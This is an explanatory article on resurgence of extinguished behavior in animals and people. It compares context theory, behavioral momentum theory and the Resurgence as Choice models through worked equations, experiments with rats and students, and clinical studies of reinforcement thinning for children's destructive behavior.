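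Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, tested the combination with 80 university students in Mexico, who played a game in which they defended the Spanish coast against aircraft. Clicking on one key destroyed the first 12 planes. For the next 24 planes that key did nothing, and only a second key worked. The students then had four test trials of four seconds each. There were four groups of 20:

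| | Second key still works | Second key stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Test at once | Neither change | Loss of reward only |
| Test after 48 hours | Delay only | Both changes |

On average over the four trials, clicking on the old key rose in every group except the one with neither change. It rose most in the group with both, which averaged 19.7 clicks a minute. That was not significantly different from 21.6, the sum of the averages for the delay group and the loss-of-reward group, and Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues concluded that the effects of the two changes were additive.

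Bouton and Trask had noted that, as far as they knew, no resurgence experiment had included a group that simply received another treatment session during the test. This experiment included two such groups, one tested immediately and the other two days later, and only the second clicked more on the old key. Time alone can therefore bring back an old behavior even while its replacement still earns rewards.

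The claim that the two effects add together is weaker. The researchers first compared the groups on the opening test trial, where loss of reward alone had no reliable effect. After seeing this, they switched to the average of all four trials, sensibly reasoning that students needed a trial to discover that the second key had stopped working. Adding the two averages also counts twice any clicks that students would have made without either change. And with 20 people in a group, finding no significant difference does not show that two quantities are equal, especially when 19.7 clicks a minute amounts to little more than one click per trial.

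The safer finding is that both changes together brought back more of the old behavior than either one alone. Context theory predicts this result, but so does any theory in which time and lost reward each contribute to relapse. Earlier experiments that combined loss of reward with a change of surroundings had mixed results. Ritchey and colleagues found that the combination caused more relapse in people than the sum of the separate effects, while Sweeney and Shahan found that it caused no extra relapse.

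### Whether the theory can be wrong

The main objection to context theory is that almost anything can count as context. Context already includes the room, the time, the animal's mood, and the kind, rate and timing of its rewards. A theorist can therefore look for something that changed if an old behavior returns, or say that the two situations were similar enough if it doesn't. The theory also can't predict how much of the behavior will return, because it has no scale for similarity. Winterbauer and Bouton found about the same resurgence after VI 10 s as after VI 30 s, though the first schedule allows three times as many rewards. Perhaps rats treat both as plentiful, but the theory doesn't predict this.

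Bouton and Trask's own experiments show how easily researchers can fit an explanation to results after the fact. Rats on the leanest schedules did not give up the old lever fastest, although the theory might predict that they would, because their reward rate changed most at the start of treatment. Bouton and Trask suggested that lean schedules also leave rats less occupied with the new lever, even though the groups did not differ reliably in how much they pressed it.

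The free pellets raised a similar problem. Pellets of the kind used in Phase 1 were part of the original training context, yet giving them produced no more pressing than giving no pellets. Bouton and Trask proposed that grain and sugar pellets were similar enough for extinction with one to carry over partly to the other. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, but they went on to test it.

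They trained 36 new rats on one lever and then stopped its food without offering a replacement. During extinction, half of the rats received free pellets of a second kind, and half received none in the chamber. As the explanation predicted, pellets of the original kind restored pressing mainly in the rats that had gone through extinction without pellets. Also as predicted, the rats that had received free pellets during extinction pressed more when those pellets stopped, while the other rats did not.

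One result still did not fit. Pellets of the original kind failed to restore pressing in the rats that had received the second kind during extinction, although they had not prevented its return in the earlier experiment. Bouton and Trask were not sure why, but suggested that the rats might have been wary of a food they had not had for eight days, which is another explanation after the fact.

Even so, the theory can be shown to be wrong. Bouton and Trask specified the relevant change before the test, and context theory and momentum theory predicted different results for the Phase 1 pellets. If those pellets had suppressed the old behavior as well as the Phase 2 pellets did, context theory would have been wrong. The experiment with two cues could just as easily have contradicted the theory, which predicted that only one cue would work even though both had accompanied food. The theory is good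 at predicting whether the old behavior will return when an experimenter controls a single cue. It is much less useful for predicting how much will return, or what happens when several things change together. RaC2, the revised choice model, partly addresses this by including the signals from reward and its absence in an equation.

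## The view that relapse is a choice between two options

Resurgence as Choice (RaC) treats the return of an old behavior as an ordinary decision about where to spend effort. A rat with two levers divides its presses according to what each lever has been worth. When the alternative lever stops producing food, the old one becomes a better choice by comparison, even though it has not improved. Timothy Shahan came to this view after helping to write the momentum equation. In 2016 he and Andrew Craig concluded that momentum theory fails to explain how reward rates affect resurgence, and a year later they proposed RaC, which drops the assumption that rewards for the alternative strengthen the old behavior.

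### The matching law

RaC builds on the matching law, which Richard Herrnstein proposed in the early 1960s. According to this law, animals divide their responses among options in proportion to the rewards they get from each. Suppose a rat can earn food on VI 30 s from a left lever and on VI 90 s from a right one. If it collects nearly every pellet, it gets about 120 an hour from the left lever and 40 from the right. Three-quarters of its food comes from the left, so the law predicts it will make three-quarters of its presses there.

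The rat gets more food by pressing both levers than by pressing only the better one. The timer for the right lever keeps running while the rat is on the left, so the longer the rat stays away, the more likely its next press on the right will produce food. By visiting the right lever occasionally, the rat can collect most of those 40 pellets and spend little time away from the left.

Researchers have found matching in pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and people, according to *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*. Most studies also find that animals choose the better option somewhat less often than the law predicts, which is called undermatching. The generalized matching equation allows for this:

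log(B_1/B_2) = s log(R_1/R_2) + log b

B_1 and B_2 are the response rates on the two options, and R_1 and R_2 are their reward rates. The bias, b, is any preference unrelated to reward rates, such as a liking for the lever nearer the door, and s is the animal's sensitivity to the difference in rewards. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives a typical s of about 0.8 in animals. With that value and no bias, the rat in the example makes 71 percent of its presses on the left instead of 75. RaC uses the strict law, in which s is 1.

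The matching law applies to animals whose rewards are steady. In the last phase of a resurgence experiment, neither lever gives food, so both reward rates are zero and the law can't be used to predict how the rat will divide its presses. RaC therefore uses remembered reward rates instead of current ones.

### How the model calculates value

In RaC, the value of a behavior is a weighted average of the reward rates it earned in past sessions, and recent sessions count most. The weights come from the temporal weighting rule, which Devenport and Devenport used in 1994 to describe how chipmunks and ground squirrels combine old and new information about food. Shahan and colleagues give the version used in RaC as:

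w_x = (1/t_x^c) / Σ(1/t_i^c)

Here w_x is the weight of session x, and t_x is the number of sessions back to it, plus one, so t is 1 for the current session, 2 for the previous one, and so on. The denominator sums over every session in the history, so the weights add up to one.

The exponent c controls how strongly recent sessions dominate:

c = λr + 1

Here, r is the running average of the behavior's reward rate, and λ is a number that researchers estimate from the data. The target and the alternative each have their own exponent c. When c is 1, the current session counts twice as much as the one before. If λ is 0.01 and the behavior has averaged 60 rewards an hour, c is 1.6 and the current session counts three times as much. A behavior that was rewarded at a high rate therefore loses value faster when its rewards stop, which fits the old finding that animals rewarded for every response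 often stop responding sooner.

The value of a behavior is then the sum of its past reward rates, R_x, each multiplied by its weight:

V = Σ w_x R_x

In the original model, the two values determine how often the animal performs the target:

B_T = k V_T / (V_T + V_Alt + 1/A)

The equation for the alternative is the same, with V_Alt in the numerator. B_T is the rate of the target behavior, and k converts values into responses per minute. A is how much the remembered rewards energize the animal, and equals a(V_T + V_Alt), where a is another number estimated from the data. When both values are high, 1/A is tiny and the animal spends nearly all its effort on the two levers. As the values fade, 1/A grows and the animal presses both less. Without this term, the equations would predict that a rat keeps pressing at full speed forever, because two worthless options can still differ in relative value.

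### A behavior that returns while losing value

Suppose a rat has three sessions in which only the target earns food, at 60 pellets an hour, then three in which only the alternative does, at the same rate. After that, nothing earns food. This example fixes c at 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

In session 6, the last with food, the unscaled weights are 1 for the current session, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 going back. The three target sessions are the oldest, and their weights add up to 0.617 of the total 2.45, or about a quarter. Multiplying 60 pellets an hour by that share gives the target a value of 15.1.

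In session 7, each earlier session moves one step further back, and the new session, which has no food, has the largest weight. The table shows the results, using *a* = 0.01 for the last column.

| Session | Target value | Alternative value | Target's share of total value | Target responding, as a percentage of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (alternative still pays) | 15.1 | 44.9 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 7 (nothing pays) | 11.8 | 25.1 | 0.32 | 30% |
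| 8 (nothing pays) | 9.6 | 17.3 | 0.36 | 31% |
| 26 (nothing pays) | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.47 | 6% |

The target loses value in every session, but the rat performs it more at first because the alternative loses value faster. The alternative's rewards are recent, and a session's unscaled weight falls by half when it moves from first to second place in the weighting, but by only a fifth when it moves from fourth to fifth. Target responding later begins to fall, even though the target's share keeps rising long afterward, because so little value remains that the rat rarely performs either behavior. This matches the usual course of resurgence, a rise followed by a decline.

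A rat is unlikely to still make a quarter of its presses on the old lever after treatment, and a larger exponent makes the example more realistic. With the exponent c fixed at 2, the target's share starts lower, at 9 percent in session 6. It nearly doubles when the alternative food stops, reaching 17 percent in session 7, and rises to 23 percent in session 8.

RaC produces resurgence only because old memories lose weight more slowly than new ones. *How do animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time* compares the temporal weighting rule with exponentially weighted averages, in which each session counts for a fixed fraction of the one after it. If that fraction is a half for both behaviors, the target's share is 11 percent in session 6. Each further session without food halves both values, so the share stays at 11 percent from then on. Responding on both levers would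 fade together, and the target behavior would not return.

The same property lets the model explain spontaneous recovery. If the rat stays in its home cage for ten days after session 6, the six sessions are 11 to 16 steps back and their weights are much more alike. The target's share rises from 25 to 44 percent, although the rat has learned nothing new about either lever. The model also roughly predicts the behavior of the students who clicked an old key more often after a 48-hour wait, while its replacement still worked.

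The evidence for the rule is weaker at longer delays. Van Allsburg and Shahan (2025), in *Further examining how animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time*, describe the rule as effective for delays under 48 hours but note that earlier research on longer delays gave results inconsistent with it. They investigated the possibility that animals drift toward random exploration as time passes. Such drift is hard to distinguish from the recovery of an old preference, because both move an animal that strongly prefers one of two options back toward an even split. The problem matters for RaC because it applies the rule to experiments lasting weeks.

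### What the revision took from context theory

In on/off training, sessions without alternative reward reduce later resurgence. But the original model, which explained resurgence by value alone, can easily predict that they will increase it.

Suppose the alternative produces no food in session 5 of the example. When the test begins in session 7, the target's value is still 11.8, but the alternative's value is 17.4 instead of 25.1 because it has produced less food. The rat therefore has less reason to stay with the alternative, and the original equation predicts target responding at 36 percent of k, compared with 30 percent after constant reward.

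In 2020 Shahan, Browning and Nall revised the model to include what rewards signal as well as what they are worth, and called it Resurgence as Choice in Context, or RaC2. It incorporates a proposal by the context theorists Schepers and Bouton, who argued that animals learn during on/off training that the target earns nothing when the alternative is rewarded, and even when the alternative earns nothing too. An animal that has learned the second part has no reason to return to the target when the alternative stops earning rewards.

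Each lesson adds a term to the response-rate equations:

B_T = k V_T / (V_T + d_1 V_Alt + d_0/A)

B_Alt = k d_1 V_Alt / (V_T + d_1 V_Alt + d_0/A)

The term d_1 represents the effect of the presence of alternative reward as a signal. It multiplies the value of the alternative, so a large d_1 moves responding away from the target. The term d_0 represents the effect of the absence of alternative reward as a signal. It multiplies 1/A, so a large d_0 reduces responding on both levers. If both terms equal 1, the equations are those of the original model.

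Both signals take time to learn:

d_1 = d_m(1 − e^(−x_on))

d_0 = d_m(1 − e^(−x_off))

The number of sessions with alternative reward is x_on, and the number without it is x_off. The terms based on these counts both rise toward the same ceiling, d_m, reaching 63 percent of it after one session and 95 percent after three.

Shahan and colleagues fitted RaC2 to an experiment with rats and estimated a ceiling of 2.70 for constant alternative reward and 10.30 for on/off training with equal sessions. With these ceilings, target responding in session 7 of the small example is 15 percent of k after constant reward and 6 percent after on/off training, so the revised model puts the two treatments in the right order.

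The correct order depends on the different ceilings, though. If both treatments had a ceiling of 10.30, the equations would put the target at 4 percent after constant reward and 6 percent after on/off training, which is the wrong order again. The learning curves alone therefore don't produce the right order in this example. On/off training must also produce a stronger discrimination, and the evidence for how much stronger comes from fitting the model to the behavior it is supposed to explain.

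RaC2 also includes only a small part of what context theorists mean by context. It has no term for the room, and its signals depend on whether the alternative earns rewards, not on the kind of reward. RaC2 could account for the results with grain and sugar pellets if d_1 applied to only one kind of pellet, but the equations don't require that. It would need a similar addition to account for the results with tones.

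Punishment experiments give the choice view some support, and their overall pattern of results is harder to reconcile with a change of context. When experimenters give rats foot shocks for the alternative behavior, the target behavior can return, at first mostly with stronger shocks. A choice model can explain this because shocks make the alternative worth less. But the equations above calculate value from rewards alone, so a researcher has to add a rule for how much value a shock removes.

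### An extension to the extinction burst

The extinction burst, a surge in responding when reward stops, looks like a problem for any theory based on value. With only one lever, the original equation reduces to kV/(V + 1/A). Once the food stops, V falls and 1/A grows, so according to the equation, pressing can only decline.

Shahan's 2022 solution was to count eating as an activity that competes with lever pressing. A rat that earns food at a high rate spends much of its time collecting and eating pellets, and it cannot press the lever while doing so. When the food stops, this competition ends at once, but the remembered value of pressing fades gradually, so for a short time the rat has both a reason to press and more time to do it. In the simplest version of the model, eating and pressing have the same value, so at very high reward rates they take up about equal shares of the rat's effort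 just before extinction begins.

This explains why bursts do not always occur. When food is scarce, the animal spends little time eating, so ending the food frees little time for pressing. Bursts should be more common after schedules that require only a few responses for each reward. An alternative source of reward should reduce or eliminate them, because it gives the animal something else to do. The abstract of a later study, reproduced on Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behavior analysts, refers to clinical case reviews consistent with this last prediction. The theory also accounts for bursts without frustration, the usual explanation, which psychologists have used for both increases and decreases in responding during extinction.

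One problem with this extension is that the theory does not specify in advance which unit of time to use. Resurgence models measure t in sessions, while the burst model measures it in minutes and drops the scaling exponent. The choice of unit changes the predictions. With an exponent of 1, the most recent unit of time always counts twice as much as the one before it, whether the unit is a minute or a day. A minute of extinction would therefore affect a rat's memory as much in one version as a whole session does in the other.

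### How well the equations fit

Shahan and colleagues fitted RaC2 to target and alternative responding in five groups of rats, four of which had some form of on/off training. The fit used five free parameters (k, a, λ and the two ceilings) and accounted for 94 percent of the variance in 205 data points. The points were group averages, one for each behavior in each session after Phase 1, plus the target rate at the end of Phase 1. The fit therefore shows much more about how well the model describes the average rat than about how well it describes individuals.

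The researchers used only five parameters for 205 points, and they did not fit a separate ceiling for each group. Earlier work with sounds had found that animals discriminate better when the signal for no food lasts longer relative to the signal for food, and that the improvement follows a straight line. The researchers assumed that the ceiling would follow a straight line too, and used that line to calculate it for three of the five groups. For the group whose unrewarded sessions were half as long as the rewarded ones, for example, the line gave 6.50, halfway between 2.70 and 10.30.

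The assumption makes the fit more impressive, but the researchers fitted the line to data from all five groups, so the middle three did not test the model on new results. In the group with the shortest unrewarded sessions, the rats returned to the target more during those sessions than the model predicted. In the group with the longest unrewarded sessions, the model predicted larger swings between rewarded and unrewarded sessions than the rats showed.

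RaC2 has done worse in studies with people. *A quantitative analysis of the effects of alternative reinforcement rate and magnitude* (Podlesnik, Ritchey and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments in which people recruited online pressed buttons for points. Resurgence occurred after relatively high rates of alternative reward, but the number of points in each reward made no difference. This is a problem for RaC2, which uses a form of the matching law that allows both the size and the frequency of a reward to affect its value. The model fitted the data poorly overall and generally predicted too little target responding. It also could not account for control groups that went through extinction without any alternative reward.

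*A quantitative analysis of the effects of target‐ and alternative‐reinforcement rate* (2025) reports the same kind of error in another human experiment. When all rewards ended, people pressed the target more and the alternative less than RaC2 predicted.

In the master's thesis *A Quantitative Analysis of Resurgence Following Downshifts in Alternative-Reinforcer Magnitude*, Ritchey (2021) found that RaC2 correctly ranked groups by how much their rewards had shrunk. But when people still received small rewards during the test, the model predicted too little resurgence at first and too much later. It also wrongly predicted that alternating between large and small rewards during treatment would reduce resurgence.

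The proposed fix for the human data is to assume that people sometimes credit a reward to the wrong response. Podlesnik and colleagues borrowed this idea, called misallocation, from existing theories of choice. It can explain the direction of RaC2's errors. During the test, the alternative usually has more remembered value than the target because its rewards are more recent. If people credit some of those rewards to the target, the difference in value is smaller than RaC2 assumes, so they will press the target more and the alternative less than the model predicts.

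Misallocation can also produce the undermatching that researchers find in ordinary choice experiments. If the rat that earns 120 pellets an hour on the left and 40 on the right credits a tenth of each lever's pellets to the other, the left lever appears to supply 112 and the right 48. The rat should then make 70 percent of its presses on the left, close to the 71 percent that the generalized equation gives with a sensitivity of 0.8. This makes the repair look less ad hoc, because the strict matching law was already known to exaggerate preference for the better option, and the human data show the same exaggeration.

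Misallocation also helps explain responses that have never been rewarded. RaC2 gives such a response a value of zero, so it predicts that nobody will make it. Yet people do, as the adults did when they touched a control circle after their points ended. With misallocation, part of the credit for earlier rewards goes to other responses, including those never rewarded. Podlesnik and colleagues found that adding misallocation improved the model's fit and allowed them to apply it to plain extinction for the first time.

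However, the extra parameter was added after the original model had failed, and adding a parameter almost always improves a fit. Misallocation also cannot explain why people in these experiments responded to the rate of reward but not to its size. Some of these problems may arise because people search deliberately, which a model of remembered value does not account for.

Testing a prediction made before the results are in is the more convincing reply to the charge that the model is fitted after the fact. The model predicts, for example, that a larger cut in alternative reward should bring back more of the target behavior. *Resurgence of destructive behavior following decreases in alternative reinforcement* (2024) describes a clinical test planned in advance. In its first experiment, therapists reduced the rewards of five participants in a fixed series of steps, and destructive behavior returned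 infrequently and often only slightly. The model predicts this for gradual reductions, but the result is a weak test of its equations because other theories also predict more relapse after a larger change. A stronger test would estimate k, a, λ and d_m from one group of animals and use the same values to predict how often another group will respond.

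## Whether leaner rewards, smaller cuts or longer treatment reduce the return

In both momentum theory and RaC, the return of an old behavior depends on quantities that an experimenter or therapist can set: how often the old behavior earned rewards, how often its replacement did, how far the replacement's rewards fall and how long treatment lasts. The table starts from the worked examples for the two equations, changes one quantity at a time and shows the rate of the target behavior in the first test session.

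| Change to the example | Momentum theory (percent of original rate) | RaC (percent of the maximum, k) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 30 |
| Target earned half as many rewards | 34 | 17 |
| Alternative earned half as many rewards | 32 | 41 |
| Alternative's rewards fall by half instead of stopping | 2.5 | 23 |
| Treatment lasts four times as long | 3 | 8 |

The examples differ in reward rates and length of treatment, so only values in the same column are comparable. Both theories predict less resurgence after leaner target rewards, a smaller cut or longer treatment, but they disagree about leaner rewards for the alternative. In momentum theory, rewards for the alternative also strengthen the target, so fewer of them lead to a weaker return. In RaC, they keep the rat at the alternative. With fewer of them, the target is already at 38 percent of the maximum in the last treatment session, compared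 with 24 percent in the original example. It then rises slightly less but reaches a higher level. This prediction depends on the parameters, and the original example can reach the higher level instead if remembered rewards energize the rat much less.

### Better rewards and larger returns

In most experiments, a richer reward for the replacement suppresses the old behavior better and leads to a larger return when that reward ends. Smith, Smith and colleagues (2017) found both effects in people in *Effects of Differential Rates of Alternative Reinforcement on Resurgence of Human Behavior*. Once the old behavior had stopped earning rewards, one group could earn a reward for a replacement about every second, another about every three seconds, and a third not at all. The richest schedule suppressed the old behavior most, and the leaner one suppressed it only partly. When all rewards ended, the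 old behavior returned in the first two groups but not in the third, and it returned most strongly after the richest schedule.

Larger rewards have the same two effects in rats. Craig, Browning and colleagues (2017), in *Resurgence and alternative-reinforcer magnitude*, trained rats to press a lever for single pellets. They then stopped rewarding those presses and gave different groups five pellets, one pellet or nothing for pressing another lever. The rats that earned five pellets stopped pressing the old lever faster than those that earned one, and went back to it more when the pellets stopped.

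RaC attributes the larger return to the greater loss of value when a more valuable alternative is no longer rewarded. The momentum equation represents reward only as rewards per hour, so five pellets delivered together would count as one reward unless a researcher redefined R_a.

Quality is harder to measure than rate or size. One method is to keep raising the number of responses required for a reward until the person gives up. Romani (2025), in *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding*, used this method with three children with developmental disabilities. Diego, who was 14, kept pressing a tablet button for YouTube videos until they took 500 presses, but for LEGO only until it took 50. Each child then completed the three-phase experiment once with the better reward and once with the poorer one, both on VI 30 s. When the rewards ended, Diego pressed the old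 button an average of 42 times a minute in the version with videos and five times a minute in the one with LEGO. The gap was smaller for Daniel, at about 10 and 2 presses a minute, and smaller still for Tilly, at 7.1 and 4.5.

Romani used the better reward for both buttons, so the experiment can't show whether using it for the old button or for the replacement made the difference. It is also doubtful that Tilly's pressing in the version with the better reward was resurgence, because she had averaged 8.2 presses a minute on the old button while the replacement still earned rewards, more than she made once all rewards had stopped. The evidence from animals is clearer. Romani describes a 2024 study in which Shahan and colleagues gave rats sugar solution or food pellets and concluded that a reward's quality affects resurgence much as its rate and magnitude do.

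No single reward rate is therefore best at every stage. Therapists usually compromise by starting with a rich reward and reducing it in steps, which makes the size of each step important.

### How the size of the cut matters

*Resurgence and downshifts in alternative reinforcement rate* (Shahan, Browning and colleagues, 2020) compared groups of rats whose food rate was cut by different amounts. The rats first pressed a target lever for food on VI 30 s. Then only an alternative lever gave food, on VI 10 s, or about 6 pellets a minute. In the last phase, one group stayed on that schedule, while the others could earn only about 3, 1.5, 0.75 or 0 pellets a minute. Pressing on the target lever increased exponentially with the size of the cut, so each additional pellet a minute lost had a larger effect than the one before.

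RaC2 described these results well, but the momentum equation also produces an exponential curve, because the rate of alternative reward is in its exponent, so we can't tell from the curve's shape which theory is right. In an example using the momentum equation, cutting the alternative from 120 rewards an hour to 60, 30 or 15 brings the target behavior back to 2.5, 10 or 19 percent of its original rate, and stopping the rewards brings it back to 37 percent.

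The second experiment by Craig and colleagues distinguishes better between the theories. Rats earned six pellets at a time, first for pressing a lever and then for pulling a chain. They did not go back to the lever when the chain's reward fell to three pellets, but when it fell to one, they returned to the lever as much as when the reward stopped altogether.

In the RaC example, halving the alternative's reward leaves the target at 23 percent, about where it was in the last treatment session. Cutting the reward to a sixth raises the target to 27 percent, close to the 30 percent it reaches when the reward stops. The momentum equation can also explain why three pellets made no visible difference. But even when reward is measured in pellets instead of deliveries, the equation's example gives 15 percent after a cut to a sixth and 37 percent after a complete stop, and the rats showed no such gap.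 Other parameters would change these figures, so the comparison supports RaC only modestly.

The results for people are less consistent. In an online experiment by Ritchey, larger cuts in the points for an alternative button brought back more pressing of the old one. But in online experiments by Podlesnik and colleagues, the number of points each reward had been worth did not affect how much the old behavior returned. These findings are hard to reconcile, because losing a large reward altogether is a bigger cut than losing a small one.

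### Thinning rewards in the clinic

These findings matter most in practice for functional communication training. Therapists first vary the consequences of a child's destructive behavior to find out what keeps it going, which may be attention, a toy or a break from work. They then teach the child to ask for that reward instead. At first, every request works. Parents can't keep that up while they cook or look after another child, so therapists gradually lengthen the periods when requests earn nothing, a process called schedule thinning. They usually add a signal that shows the child when asking will work. Each step makes asking less rewarding, so it could bring the destructive behavior back.

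*Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* (Briggs, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 25 such treatments of 20 people aged 2 to 19, most of whom had an intellectual disability. Destructive behavior increased during at least one thinning step in 19 of the treatments, or 76 percent. This happened in all eight treatments of behavior that had earned an escape from demands, and in six of the nine treatments of behavior that had earned toys or other objects. Destructive behavior increased in 47 of the 111 individual thinning steps, or 42 percent.

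The 76 percent depends heavily on how Briggs and colleagues defined resurgence. They counted resurgence at a step if any of its first three sessions had a higher rate of destructive behavior than all of the last five sessions of the previous step. If the rates fluctuated at random, the highest of those eight sessions would fall in the new step 37.5 percent of the time. The true chance rate is lower, because ties did not count and are common when many sessions pass without any destructive behavior. Still, the rule can count a small fluctuation as resurgence, and a treatment with many steps has many chances to meet it.

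But many of the increases were large. In the steps that counted as resurgence, the highest rate of the old behavior averaged 13 percent of its pre-treatment rate in the previous step and 66 percent in the new one. Mitteer, Greer and colleagues report in *On the scope and characteristics of relapse when treating severe destructive behavior* that resurgence again occurred in 76 percent of 25 consecutive treatments and in about a third of the thinning steps.

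These relapses usually did not ruin the treatment. In the study from which Briggs and colleagues took their records, 88 percent of the treatments reached a schedule with unrewarded periods of at least four minutes while destructive behavior stayed low. For some families, though, even a brief return can lead to an injury.

Larger cuts also seem to bring back more destructive behavior in the clinic. Shahan and Greer (2021) found this pattern in *Destructive behavior increases as a function of reductions in alternative reinforcement*, a reanalysis of data from earlier treatments. Old records can't separate the effect of a cut's size from that of its place in the treatment, but the second experiment in *Resurgence of destructive behavior following decreases in alternative reinforcement* varied the order. Five new participants went through the same thinning steps as the first five, but some had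 large cuts early. Destructive behavior returned most often, and generally most strongly, when large cuts came early.

Both theories can explain why timing matters. Early in treatment, the old behavior has gone through little extinction and was rewarded recently. The experiment does not show whether a therapist can safely make a large cut after several small ones have gone well.

### Longer treatment

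The theories' predictions differ more for long treatments than for short ones. In the momentum equation, each added session removes the same proportion of the behavior that would otherwise return. In RaC, old memories fade more and more slowly, so each added session removes a smaller proportion than the one before. In the two examples, extending treatment from four times its original length to eight times lowers the target behavior from 3 to 0.1 percent in the momentum equation, but only from 8 to 4 percent in RaC.

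Shahan, Browning and Nall (2019), in *Resurgence as Choice in Context*, tested a range of treatment lengths in rats and found that longer treatment reduced resurgence only slightly. Winterbauer and colleagues had found no reduction, even after 36 sessions. Clinical results are similar. Mitteer and colleagues cite a study of children by Greer and colleagues that covered a much wider range of treatment lengths than their first study and still found no consistent effect. They also cite a review of 40 clinical cases, in which time in treatment correlated only weakly, and not significantly, with the size of the return.

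These results count against momentum theory more than RaC, because momentum theory predicts that the old behavior will nearly disappear after long treatment. RaC fits a small effect better, but it can't easily explain finding none. The evidence gives therapists little reason to delay thinning rewards just to add more sessions at the richest schedule.

### Rewards for the old behavior

Podlesnik and Shahan (2009), in *Behavioral momentum and relapse of extinguished operant responding*, provide some of the main evidence that a richer history of reward makes the old behavior more likely to return. Animals worked for food under two signals, one of which also came with free food. Before extinction, they responded more slowly under the signal with free food. After extinction, they relapsed more under that signal in tests of resurgence, renewal and reinstatement. However, Nevin and colleagues later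 found more resurgence in pigeons after lean target rewards than after rich ones.

Podlesnik and Shahan measured relapse relative to the response rate before extinction, which matters because that rate differed between the two signals. Suppose an animal used to press 20 times a minute under one signal and 40 under the other. If it now presses four times a minute under both, that is 20 percent of its old rate under the first signal and 10 percent under the second. Relapse then looks twice as large under the first signal, even though the animal presses equally often under both.

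The same problem affects the most direct clinical comparison. Mitteer and colleagues combined four studies of 18 boys and six girls, most of them autistic, who came to three university-affiliated clinics for severe destructive behavior. Each child went through two versions of functional communication training, in settings that differed in features such as the color of the lights and posters. Only one version included a change recommended on the basis of momentum theory.

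In one group, therapists used leaner rewards for destructive behavior before treatment in one version than in the other, such as VI 90 s against VI 20 s. In a second group, they used leaner rewards for asking during treatment, such as VI 72 s against VI 4 s. A third group had three times as many treatment sessions in one version, and a fourth combined all three changes. Each reward was usually 20 seconds with whatever had maintained the destructive behavior. Once destructive behavior had fallen enough in both versions, typically by at least 85 percent, therapists stopped rewarding either behavior.

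Mitteer and colleagues compared the first three sessions after the rewards stopped. They excluded three children whose destructive behavior had not meaningfully returned in either version, leaving 21 data sets. They measured the return as a proportion of the child's baseline (the average rate in the last five sessions before treatment) and also in responses per minute. In the table, a negative number means the change made resurgence worse for the median child.

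| Change | Children with less resurgence, by proportion of baseline | Median reduction | Children with less resurgence, by raw rate | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaner target reward | 6 of 6 | 67% | 3 of 6 | 10% |
| Leaner alternative reward | 1 of 3 | −97% | 1 of 3 | −48% |
| Longer treatment | 4 of 6 | 47% | 4 of 6 | 37% |
| All three | 6 of 6 | 64% | 4 of 6 | 32% |

Leaner target reward and the combined approach look clearly best when resurgence is measured as a proportion of baseline, since they helped every child. Leaner target reward helped only half of the children when resurgence is measured by raw rate, and longer treatment had the largest median reduction. The raw-rate results could easily be due to chance with groups this small. If a change made no difference and each child were equally likely to do better or worse, at least four of six children would improve about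 a third of the time, and all six would improve less than 2 percent of the time.

The measures disagree because leaner rewards before treatment can raise the baseline. A child who gets a toy back after one or two hits may stop hitting for a while, but a child on a leaner schedule may hit many times before getting it. Dividing by that higher baseline makes any later return look smaller. In the test, Owen, a 15-year-old boy, averaged 11 destructive responses a minute in the version with leaner target reward and 9.8 in the other. The leaner reward made his behavior slightly worse, but it appeared to help when the researchers divided each figure by its baseline. The choice of measure did not matter for Erica, a 16-year-old who had all three changes. She averaged one response a minute in the version with those changes and 5.5 in the other.

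The proportion is the natural measure for testing momentum theory, because the equation predicts the target's rate as a proportion of its original rate. By that measure, the theory's prediction about target reward succeeded. Parents and therapists have more reason to care about the raw rate, because injuries depend on how often a child hits now. RaC predicts response rates directly, so the weak raw results do little to support it either.

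Rewarding the target behavior less often also has a drawback that neither measure includes. Before treatment, children on the leaner schedules averaged 6.3 destructive responses a minute, and one child averaged more than 11. Mitteer and colleagues suggest that therapists might reserve this approach for behavior that poses no immediate danger, such as ripping paper. Therapists also cannot control how often the behavior earned rewards before the child came to the clinic.

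Two of the three children relapsed more after leaner alternative reward, which counts against momentum theory by either measure. The RaC example gives a higher level of the old behavior in this situation, but three children are too few to provide much support for RaC. Leaner target reward alone might have produced the whole effect of the combined approach, so it's unclear whether all three changes contributed. Mitteer and colleagues conclude that momentum theory is an imperfect guide to treatment and recommend considering choice models such as RaC.

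### Using the equations in advance

Researchers could test the theories more strictly by using the equations to design treatments in advance, but they seldom do. *On the Prospective Application of Behavioral Momentum Theory and Resurgence as Choice* covers ten behavior-analysis journals from 2014 to 2024 and identifies 72 relevant articles that mention either model. Only 15 of these aimed to reduce problem behavior, and only seven used the models to plan or adjust treatment or to predict its results.

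Three of the seven found that treatments based on the models worked better and held up better than ordinary ones. Two found that the length of treatment made little difference to resurgence, and one found no reliable difference between rates of alternative reward. The remaining study tested cuts of different sizes, and its results broadly matched RaC. The record is mixed, although the review describes the models' apparent benefits as enormous.

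The review partly blames a lack of training, since behavior analysts can qualify without studying quantitative models. The equations also contain quantities with no obvious meaning in a clinic, such as λ and a in RaC. To make a prediction for a particular child, a therapist has to estimate these values from limited data or borrow them from other people or animals.

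## Whether practice with an unrewarded replacement prevents the return

Rewarding the replacement less often lets more of the old behavior continue during treatment, and longer treatment does little to prevent the old behavior's return. In on/off training, which researchers call contingency discrimination training, the experimenter rewards the replacement only in every other session and never rewards the old behavior. A rat can therefore learn that the old lever gives no reward even when the new one gives none.

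Schepers and Bouton tested this with rats whose new lever gave food on a variable-interval (VI) 10 s schedule in odd-numbered sessions and nothing in even-numbered ones. When the food then stopped for good, these rats did not go back to the old lever, while rats that had earned food on the same schedule in every session went back to it strongly. The alternating rats had also earned less food, which can reduce resurgence by itself, so Schepers and Bouton gave a third group a constant VI 17.5 s schedule with the same average rate. Those rats went back to the old lever too, so the lower average rate can't explain why the alternating rats did not.

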